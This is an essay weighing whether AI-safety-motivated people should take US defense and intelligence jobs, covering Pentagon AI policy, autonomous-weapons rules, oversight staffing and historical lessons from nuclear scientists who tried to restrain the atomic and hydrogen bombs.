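# Should people motivated by AI safety take defense and intelligence jobs?

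## Which jobs are meant and what is at stake

Armed forces and intelligence agencies, especially in the United States, are adopting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) quickly and want to hire people who understand it. Some people with the right skills are safety-motivated, meaning they choose their work mainly to reduce the risk of large-scale harm from advanced AI. They disagree about whether to take these jobs. Supporters say people on the inside can improve the rules, testing and security of military AI. Critics say those who take the jobs would share in wrongdoing, speed up military AI or lend it legitimacy.

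The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that works against weapons of mass destruction, advertised for a computer scientist to test and evaluate AI at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. The person in the post attacks AI systems under realistic conditions to see where they break, looks for "failure modes and low-probability risks", and builds assurance cases, which are documented arguments for how much confidence a system deserves. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a job list for people who want to do as much good as they can, carried a post with the same title and location under "AI safety & policy", with an August 2026 deadline. A machine learning engineer who has spent some years studying how AI models fail would find much of the daily work familiar, but not the employer or the security clearance. The government grants this official permission to see classified information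 after an investigation and can withdraw it.

### What each job touches

The tester at Fort Belvoir measures, reports and recommends. The advertised duties don't include the power to block a system, and a tester can show how often a system fails without having any say in what failure rate is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the risk limits for defense systems to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems, and points out that governments have not yet agreed on an equivalent for AI.

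Testers also work under leaders who want to field AI quickly. In the AI strategy issued in January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an end to "blockers" in areas including "test and evaluation and certification". He might have meant obstacles to testing, but the sentence goes on to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he meant that testing itself is an obstacle. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

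Policy staff write the rules that testers apply. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines these roughly as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon's policy office drafted the 2023 version of the directive, and the deputy secretary approved it. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the drafting, described the same division of labor in reviews of individual weapons, where a working group gathers the information but senior reviewers "are ultimately making the call" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

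Drafting still matters, because the definition settles which systems the directive covers. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande complain that officials still take the definition to mean a drone or a missile. They want it to also cover the software that picks targets and directs the drones. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that tighter wording would be enough. A drafter who got Bondar and Mande's view adopted would bring that software under the rules. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year, so drafters will have regular chances to change the definition.

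The same memorandum shows roughly what the other jobs involve. Some people write test methods rather than run tests. Trump gave the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for the whole national security system. Other people secure models. The NSA's AI Security Center is to help AI companies protect their most advanced systems, including from "distillation attacks", in which a rival copies a model by training another on its outputs. The help may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly experts attack a system, and staff vetting. These workers can find security flaws and press for fixes, but the partnerships are with "willing" companies, so the company decides what to fix.

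Intelligence analysts study foreign AI, which Trump told the intelligence agencies to prioritize. Analysts decide what the evidence supports and how confidently to state it. Elected and appointed officials decide how to respond, though an estimate of how close a rival is can largely determine their decision.

Officials who buy systems choose vendors and write contracts, but Hegseth has limited their discretion. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and he ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use the model for anything the law permits. A buyer can probably still ask for test results, incident reports and better security, since none of those restricts use.

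The last group is the people who build targeting or surveillance software. The best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, the program that Google employees protested against in 2018. According to CSIS, the deputy defense secretary made it a formal program of record in March 2026. Hegseth's strategy also includes a project to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it. Builders decide what an operator sees, how the software ranks its suggestions and whether it warns that the data are old, though they do not choose the targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* recounts how, early in the 2026 war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records labeled a military facility,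 reportedly because the data were outdated. That does not show that an AI system made the mistake, but careful builders and testers look for this kind of fault.

### Staff, contractors and company employees

An insider is someone whom a defense or intelligence organization employs, takes on secondment or clears to work within it. This includes government staff and many contractors, whose daily work can be similar. Steampunk, a private company, advertised for a scientist to measure the accuracy, robustness, bias and safety of AI systems, which is nearly the same work as the Fort Belvoir job. But government employees can have authority that contractors lack. In another advertisement, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency sought a manager of nuclear weapons data software who "oversees the work of government and contract employees" and assigns it. Contractors work under contracts that someone else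 wrote, and US procurement rules allow only government employees to set policy and award contracts.

An engineer who trains models at an AI company with military customers may affect how those models behave in military hands more than any tester does, because the Pentagon does not build its own leading models. It plans, for instance, to put commercial models such as Grok on its classified and unclassified networks. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* interprets this as a shift in who holds decision-making authority. Most company employees, however, have no clearance and cannot see what the customer does with the product. They have leverage through their employer's terms of sale, but the government is working to reduce it. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially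 change it without approval. When Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

### Four worries and why they lead to the Pentagon

People motivated by AI safety mostly worry about four dangers: loss of control, misuse, accidental war and concentrated power. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours lists close versions of all four among its pressing world problems.

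Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their operators did not intend and that people can no longer correct them. Alignment is the effort to make a system's aims match what people want. Military use increases the danger because the systems may direct weapons and because secrecy keeps most outside researchers from examining them. In the Department of War strategy, Hegseth told his staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Trump's memorandum, issued five months later, is somewhat more cautious. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and it makes research on controllability a priority. Someone has to turn that definition into a test that a system can fail, and a person motivated by AI safety could understandably want to take part.

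Misuse means using AI to cause harm on purpose, for example by breaking into power grids or designing a pathogen. Defense and intelligence agencies can help prevent it, since they have the means to catch foreign thieves and saboteurs and to help companies keep models away from such people. They can also add to the risk, because they are major users of offensive tools, and a method for finding weaknesses in software can be used for attack as well as defense.

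War by accident means fighting that no government chose. The Pentagon's directive, first issued in 2012, aimed to limit failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The Federation of American Scientists reported that the causes it named include human error, coding mistakes, broken communications and enemy hacking. The fear is that if two automated forces are near each other, one such failure could lead to an exchange of fire before any commander could stop it. The number of these systems is about to grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts, ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027. Senators included a ban on letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon in their 2026 draft of the annual defense bill.

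Concentrated power is the most political of the four. A government that wants to watch or coerce its population has so far needed many willing people, and some of them refuse. AI that does the watching and fighting would remove that check. Trump's memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which protects people only as far as the law already does. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The worry is greatest about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. People often compare a government project to build AGI to the Manhattan Project. If a state ran or directed such a project, a few officials might control the result, and the people already working inside the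 security agencies might be the only ones in a position to object.

### Four questions about the offer

These worries explain why a safety-motivated person might look at the Fort Belvoir job. Whether to take it depends on four further questions.

80,000 Hours rests much of its case for such careers on the hope of having influence, but an engineer in exactly the right post can still change nothing, because a senior official can overrule their report. The job may also change the engineer's views. Scholars use "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" is a plain example, and someone who hears that every day for years may come to accept it.

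The engineer's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if they take the job and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the engineer would catch ten serious faults in a year and the next candidate would catch eight. The engineer's counterfactual impact is then two faults. If the next candidate cares little about rare failures and would catch three, it is seven. The impact therefore depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined it. The impact can also be negative, because good testing makes a system trustworthy and commanders field trustworthy systems sooner. That would be capabilities acceleration, which means making AI systems more powerful, or more widely deployed, sooner than they would otherwise be.

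Calculations about faults will not persuade someone who thinks the work is wrong in itself. The usual charge is complicity, moral responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. If a strike is unjust, the people who built and tested the software behind it may be complicit, and it is not obviously a defense that others would have done the same. Whether the work is wrong could easily differ from job to job, even within the same agency. Guarding a model against theft is very different from improving software that picks targets.

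The engineer could instead apply to NIST, the civilian agency for measurement and standards, which has advertised for people to test generative AI. Security Level 5, an organization outside government, sought a director to work with national security institutions on protecting advanced AI from hostile states, according to the Effective Altruism board. The engineer could also join an AI company, or refuse military work and campaign against it. Congress is another possibility. In 2026, Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the coming revision of the directive he had once rewritten, and that a law putting human beings at the center of decisions to use force was "a great example of a place where Congress could make a difference".

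## The argument for influence from inside, and its record

Most people who recommend defense and intelligence jobs to safety-motivated people expect an insider to influence what the government does with AI. In *AI safety in national security*, a career review from late 2026, 80,000 Hours argues that government spending shapes what AI companies build, so insiders can push for or against particular safety features. It also argues that the US government has the money and power to defend against other people's dangerous AI, and that relatively few people in the field know the full range of risks, so one more who does could matter a good deal.

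The review lists several drawbacks. The jobs carry a real risk of doing harm, for instance by making a dangerous deployment look respectable. Getting in takes a long time, much of the work is secret, most posts are in or near Washington, and many restrict what employees can say and how they live. A newcomer may have no colleagues who are there mainly because of AI safety. Applicants also have to be comfortable working beside the military and serving American interests specifically. Many of the roles need less technical skill than people expect, and clear writing, social skills and the ability to brief busy people often matter more. That makes sense if testers and drafters mostly advise a senior official who makes the decision, because their influence then depends on persuading that official.

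The argument has five premises:

1. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use advanced AI whether or not safety-motivated people join them.
2. Their rules and purchases shape AI well beyond the military.
3. Few of the people already inside understand the risks of advanced AI.
4. A well-placed insider can change what the organization decides.
5. The changes last.

The argument keeps some force even if the last premise is only partly true, since a good rule that lasts two years still does good during that time. It depends more on the other premises.

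Members of the effective altruism movement, where much of this debate takes place, disagree about whether to seek such jobs and how to get them. Some recommend serving in the military first, since a few years of service can bring credibility, contacts and often a clearance. High Impact Defense, a network for people interested in these careers, might ease the isolation that the review warns about. Others doubt that government careers move fast enough. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reports that many technical staff, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, think companies may be able to hand AI research over entirely to AI in 2027, or else in 2028 or 2029. If they are right, someone who enlists now, or who waits a year for a clearance and then works up from a junior post, could miss the most important decisions.

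In February 2026 the argument turned to legitimacy, after OpenAI made a deal with the Department of War and critics called on career sites to stop listing OpenAI's jobs. A site that lists a job vouches for the employer to some extent, and that must apply at least as much when the employer is the Pentagon. The site can answer that it recommends the job, not the institution. That answer seems fair for jobs finding faults in AI systems, but weaker for jobs building targeting software.

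### Adoption will go ahead, but its form is open

The agencies will almost certainly use AI anyway. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Hegseth announced the new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. Two months later, the officials setting it up had given themselves until December 4 to direct the services on career fields for robotics and until January 7 to nominate a commander, according to a timetable Vincent obtained. A command of this kind needs authorization from Congress, but the officials wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Officials prepared to proceed without Congress will not stop because some machine learning engineers decline to work for them.

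The Pentagon will use AI for something, but that doesn't mean it would use AI for the same purposes, at the same speed and with the same amount of testing whoever worked there. If a system is ready to field only because of a particular engineer's skill, the military would not have fielded it without that engineer, or at least not so soon.

The claim that military purchases shape AI more widely is only partly convincing. It is plausible for weapons and surveillance tools, where governments are the main customers, but weaker for general-purpose models, which companies sell to everyone. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, a small amount compared with what the largest of them earn from other customers.

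In the June 2026 White House memorandum, Trump made the government a more forceful customer by telling agencies to end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. He limited any exception to a year. The policies include reliability and controllability, which a safety-motivated person would welcome, but also rapid adoption and a ban on companies keeping the power to switch their systems off. An insider who wants to use the government's purchasing power for safety therefore has to win an argument about policy first. Until then, officials can use that power against a company that insists on safeguards.

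The US government's rules probably influence other countries more than its purchases do. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, called the original "in many ways the world's first policy statement" on the subject, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy on President Biden's National Security Council, told 80,000 Hours that regulating AI at home would be a "costly signal" to Beijing that Washington takes the risks seriously. He was talking about AI in general rather than military AI in particular, and he put China's own sense of the risks first. If he is right, Beijing presumably also notices when Washington loosens its rules.

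### Expertise is scarce, and so are the posts

A review published on October 14, 2026 offers good evidence that the Pentagon lacks people who understand AI risk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different AI system for tasks such as identifying targets or processing surveillance. NPR reports that six said their teams had found risks in using the system in operations. Four said their projects' requirements were not in line with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, which the tenets encourage.

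Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that some were at an early stage. But these officials also told the auditors that more access to people who know the guidelines would help them, which is roughly the help safety-motivated people hope to give.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division got permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. GAO auditors concluded that the Pentagon "is unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing". Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April 2026. The working council for responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division had been busy with other work,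 including guidance on generative AI. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO that it should address the staffing problem and clarify the council's duties and meetings, but had done neither by October 22.

Expertise is indeed scarce, but partly because the Pentagon has left empty the posts that would supply it, which weakens the argument for influence from inside. Trump's memorandum does tell agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to bring in technical AI talent, and to set up a reserve of outside experts they can call on. The government clearly wants people who understand AI, but it seems less eager to hire people whose main task is to check how others use it. An applicant motivated by safety may therefore have to take a job whose purpose is AI adoption and do the safety work within it.

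That might still be worthwhile, if the applicant can show commanders that safety serves them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". On this view, a system that fails unpredictably is a bad weapon. The argument works well for reliability, but it is much less help to someone who objects to a surveillance system that works perfectly.

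### The directive on autonomous weapons

Paul Scharre is probably the best example of an insider who shaped American policy on military AI. He served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan before working at the Pentagon. There he led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, according to *Noteworthy*, his guide to the later revision (Scharre, 2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the directive. Scharre shares some of the AI safety movement's fears, though he did not come from it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared the danger of automated forces to stock market flash crashes, in which computers trade faster than people can step in, and asked whether there could be a "flash war".

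The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. These officials include the undersecretary for policy (DefenseScoop, 2023), so the approval does not rest only with the people who build weapons.

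It is hard to tell whether all this changed any decision. In 2022 Horowitz confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full review, ten years after the directive created it. The prospect of a review may have deterred people from proposing risky weapons, which would be a success. They may instead have designed weapons to fit the exceptions, or the technology may not have been ready. Horowitz thought the policy had succeeded so far, but the public record is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

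The 2023 revision added a senior oversight group and clarified which office does what. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the Pentagon with taking process seriously but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. Insiders got a procedure for deciding about weapons but no limit on which weapons the military may build, so someone who joined the Pentagon hoping to ban a type of weapon would have been disappointed in both 2012 and 2023.

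The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, has lasted as a procedure. It was set to expire on November 21, 2022, unless officials acted to keep it. They updated it in 2017, under Trump, and replaced it in January 2023, under Biden. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the 2023 text as the latest.

The directive's future is less secure. Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon until early September 2026 to issue a new version. Just Security was still debating what the update should contain in late July, and the Pentagon had apparently not published one by early December. In his order, Trump asked for a directive that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities" and did not mention human judgment over the use of force. Even the existing version offers limited protection, because Hegseth's new board can waive requirements that are not in statute.

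The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would make the central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association. If the provision passes, defense secretaries will have to follow wording that Scharre's group put into an internal policy in 2012, even if they might prefer to drop it. But the wording is flexible enough that an official who wants very little human involvement can argue that very little is appropriate.

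### Principles, a declaration and a presidential memorandum

Outsiders wrote much of the Pentagon's best-known statement of AI ethics. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of advisers led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed the principles in 2019, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020. The principles are that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability is closest to the concerns of AI safety, because it requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

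A year later the Pentagon issued six tenets for putting the principles into practice, which the GAO used in its 2026 review. They are still in place but have little force. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Czyz told NPR, and not a formal instruction to the department. An official whose project ignores the tenets does not break a rule. Someone who helps write such a document may feel that they have achieved a lot, but getting hundreds of project teams to act on it is harder.

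The State Department, working with the Pentagon, promoted similar ideas abroad in the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that join it say they will review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, train operators and test systems properly. More than fifty governments had joined by the end of 2024. The declaration is voluntary and no one checks compliance, so in the United States it is only about as strong as the domestic rules that carry it out.

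The most ambitious and shortest-lived of these documents was the national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25) that Biden signed in October 2024. National Security Council staff led the drafting, as his 2023 executive order had instructed. An accompanying framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It also required safeguards such as risk assessments and human oversight for other high-impact uses. EPIC notes the emphasis on human rights, civil liberties and privacy.

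Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" with one sentence in June 2026, a little over nineteen months after Biden signed it. Staff had spent most of a year negotiating the text with a dozen agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

Observers disagree about how much changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Trump's memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) considers the same memorandum together with an executive order on AI security from that week and finds a "more cautious, custodial stance". Small Wars Journal compares the memorandum with Biden's, while Klare compares it with Trump's own position in early 2025, when he set out to remove Biden's rules on advanced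 AI.

The text gives some support to both. Trump kept the requirement for testing and made it policy that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is close to the 2020 terms "reliable" and "governable". He promised to respect constitutional rights and privacy but left out the specific list of forbidden uses. He also ordered a new governance policy for national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days. Insiders will have helped to write these, but because the annex is secret, the public cannot judge whether they improved it.

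### Human control of nuclear launch

The commitment to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons has fared better. Pentagon policy officials led the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Diplomats tried to spread the commitment through the Political Declaration, but it appeared only in the first version, in February 2023, and not in the one that other governments joined that November. A year later, Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

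Biden's officials also put the commitment into the framework that accompanied his 2024 memorandum, and Trump removed that copy when he rescinded the associated guidance. But Congress had already declared, in the defense bill it passed in December 2024, that it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. That statement carries no penalty, and the ban in the senators' 2026 draft would be firmer.

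It probably helped that the commitment required the armed forces to give up almost nothing they wanted. Few commanders want a machine to start a nuclear war, and a president has an obvious interest in keeping that decision. The insiders who wrote the commitment down still did something useful, especially in getting a rival power to say the same.

### The civilian-harm offices

The rules on civilian harm did require the military to give something up, mainly time and staff. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The following year, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce such deaths. Under the plan, the Pentagon created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placed specialists in the commands that run operations. The specialists helped commanders understand who lived and worked around a target, and helped investigate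 when something went wrong. The plan matters for AI, even though it was not an AI program, because software that suggests targets faster leaves people less time to notice that a building is a school.

Congress wrote the center into law in December 2022, which should have made it one of the hardest of these reforms to undo, but in 2025 Hegseth's Pentagon moved to close both the center and the policy office that supported it, and cut the specialist staff. It also cut the office that oversees weapons testing. A defense secretary who does not want a center that the law requires can still leave it with almost no staff. The Responsible AI Division has lost staff too, though more quietly, and seven of its ten desks were empty.

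### How long insiders' rules have lasted

Whether a rule lasts seems to depend more on what the leadership wants than on the rule's legal form. The form does explain part of the record, since a presidential memorandum is easy to reverse and NSM-25 did not survive the next president. But any defense secretary since 2012 could have canceled the directive on autonomous weapons, and none has. The civilian protection center was backed by statute but still lost its staff within about three years. Rules have lasted when commanders could see them as a way to get weapons that work and stay under command, but have been fragile when they protected people outside the military, such as civilians near a target or citizens under surveillance.

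This record is incomplete and probably makes insiders look less effective than they are. If a tester persuades a program manager to fix a fault, or an adviser talks a superior out of a bad idea, there is no public trace. Supporters of inside work can fairly say that such cases exist, but they can't assume there are many, because nobody can count them from outside.

An insider can try to get a rule into statute, but that is also difficult. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, yet Wiblin points out that tough AI rules still lack the two-thirds support in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. He sees more hope in measures that both parties already like and in funding bills that Congress has to pass. Congress also passes a defense bill every year. The nuclear policy became law through that bill, and the phrase about human judgment might become law the same way.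 Insiders can supply wording and technical advice for such provisions, but they need allies in Congress to pass them.

The premise that changes last therefore holds for some risks but is mostly false for others. Someone who mainly fears loss of control or accidental war can point to the directive, the nuclear commitment and the language on controllability that Trump kept. These achievements are modest but have survived changes of government. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power has much less to point to, because the clearest protection against that danger, the 2024 list of forbidden uses, was gone in less than two years.

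## What scientists inside nuclear weapons programs restrained

Most of what insiders do about military AI is too secret or too recent to judge, but the record on nuclear weapons is much longer. Archives have released many of the reports by scientists inside the weapons programs, so historians can study advice that officials ignored as well as advice they took. Many of these scientists feared what they were building and hoped to limit it from inside, as safety-motivated people now hope to limit military AI.

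### Advice on using the bomb

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, asked the government not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed first demonstrating it to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. The scientists argued largely from American interests. They said a surprise attack might destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. If no agreement was possible, an attack would start an arms race at once, when the United States would do better to delay the race and lengthen its lead. They accepted that the bomb might be used later if the United Nations and the American public approved. They also guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American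 head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years and six weeks after the first American test.

The forecast was good, but it came too late to have much effect. The Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on nuclear policy, had already recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted it, remembered "a kind of soundproof wall" around the scientists, who could talk to people in Washington but never got a reaction.

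Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi had better access because they sat on the committee's scientific panel, and the committee asked for their opinion. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that they had no special competence in political or military problems. They also recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking for ideas on cooperation. On June 21 the committee, which already favored using the bomb, agreed with them about its use. On informing the Soviet Union, it suggested only that President Truman mention a new kind of weapon at the Potsdam conference, according to a history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's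 information office.

Leo Szilard wrote the 1939 letter that Albert Einstein signed to urge work on the bomb. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels and then held it until August. An aide to Stimson filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). At Oak Ridge, the military stopped people from passing the petition around because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer, who had signed the panel's advice to use the bomb a month earlier, talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating the petition, saying that scientists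 had no business applying political pressure.

Truman would probably have used the bomb even if he had read the petition, because his main advisers favored using it. On July 26 the Allies published surrender terms, which Japan did not accept, so he could have concluded that he had met the petition's main condition. But the terms did not mention the bomb or the emperor's future, and a president who had read the scientists' arguments might have added a clearer warning. The effect of proposing a demonstration is harder to guess, because Truman never heard of that option, according to the Nuclear Museum's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?*.

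The signers suffered for a petition that the president never read. Officials later drew up lists that marked each signer "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' details with the petition, concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate. Few signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get a clearance, and others no longer wanted the work.

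### Leaving Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British bomb effort because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He told the National Security Archive that he had thought of the weapon in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind, but worried that German scientists might not have the same scruples. He moved to Los Alamos in early 1944. In the memoir excerpted as *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave. The security chief showed Rotblat's superior a thick file of allegations that Rotblat was a spy. The chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving.

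Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project. His reasons might have persuaded others who had joined out of fear of Germany, which is presumably why the security chief wanted him to keep quiet. Someone who takes a secret job for one particular reason may not find out when that reason disappears. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, and they apparently made little effort to tell the Americans. David Hawkins, Oppenheimer's assistant, said in IEER's *Always the Target* that the scientists had no idea that officials had apparently rejected Germany as the first target as early as May 1943.

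Rotblat also asked other scientists with moral qualms about the work why they had stayed. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether the calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives, and others feared for their careers. He believed scientists with such qualms were a minority, and most were content to let others decide how their work was used.

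Rotblat's departure may have had more causes than he described. In *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the British partly pushed him out. They were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists and found it simpler to remove everyone from their team who was not British. Brown also points out that Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British atomic program. His leaving restrained nothing at the time, but it freed him to campaign. He later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control.

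### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The scientists with the best access probably sat on the General Advisory Committee, which advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb program. Oppenheimer chaired the committee. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the committee's word on technical matters "had almost always been controlling". After the first Soviet test, the commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be up to a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb.

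At the General Advisory Committee's October 1949 meeting, all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Their report warned that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil "considered in any light", but they tied the promise to an invitation to other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could detect a test if another country cheated. The same report asked for more work on small atomic bombs for the battlefield, so the members were not against nuclear weapons in general. They opposed the hydrogen bomb even though they gave it a better than even chance of success within five years.

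In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told Truman they could not finally resolve the question themselves. Three of the five sided with the scientists. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. They also complained that scientists who advised on strategy were outside their jurisdiction, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. In a seven-minute meeting on January 31, 1950, the secretaries of state and defense and the commission's chairman brought Truman a recommendation to go ahead. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, everyone nodded, and he said he had no choice.

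The committee's members had kept to the secrecy rules, while supporters of the bomb lobbied Congress, the Pentagon and the White House. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he heard, but should also have heard a third, which was to propose a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. The United States could have checked compliance without sending inspectors into the Soviet Union. Fermi and Rabi had come close to suggesting this, and there is no record that anyone asked them to say more. Bundy suspects that Oppenheimer, disgusted by the other side's lobbying, flatly opposed the bomb, a position that was easier to reject.

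In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considers what would have happened if Truman had followed the advice. He assumes that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead anyway. In his worst plausible case, it tests a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it actually did, and the United States tests one between September 1955 and April 1956. In the case he thinks most likely, the Soviet test comes years later, because Soviet scientists have no American test to spur them on and give them clues. He argues that the United States would have been safe in both cases because it had a large stock of atomic bombs.

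Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks no president could have avoided severe political damage if the Soviets had built the weapon first. There is also little reason to think the Soviets would have shown restraint in return. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness. So the advice was probably safe to follow but unlikely to prevent the weapon from being built. York himself gave much less than even odds to the best outcome, in which the delay lasted until leaders more interested in arms control could deal with the bomb.

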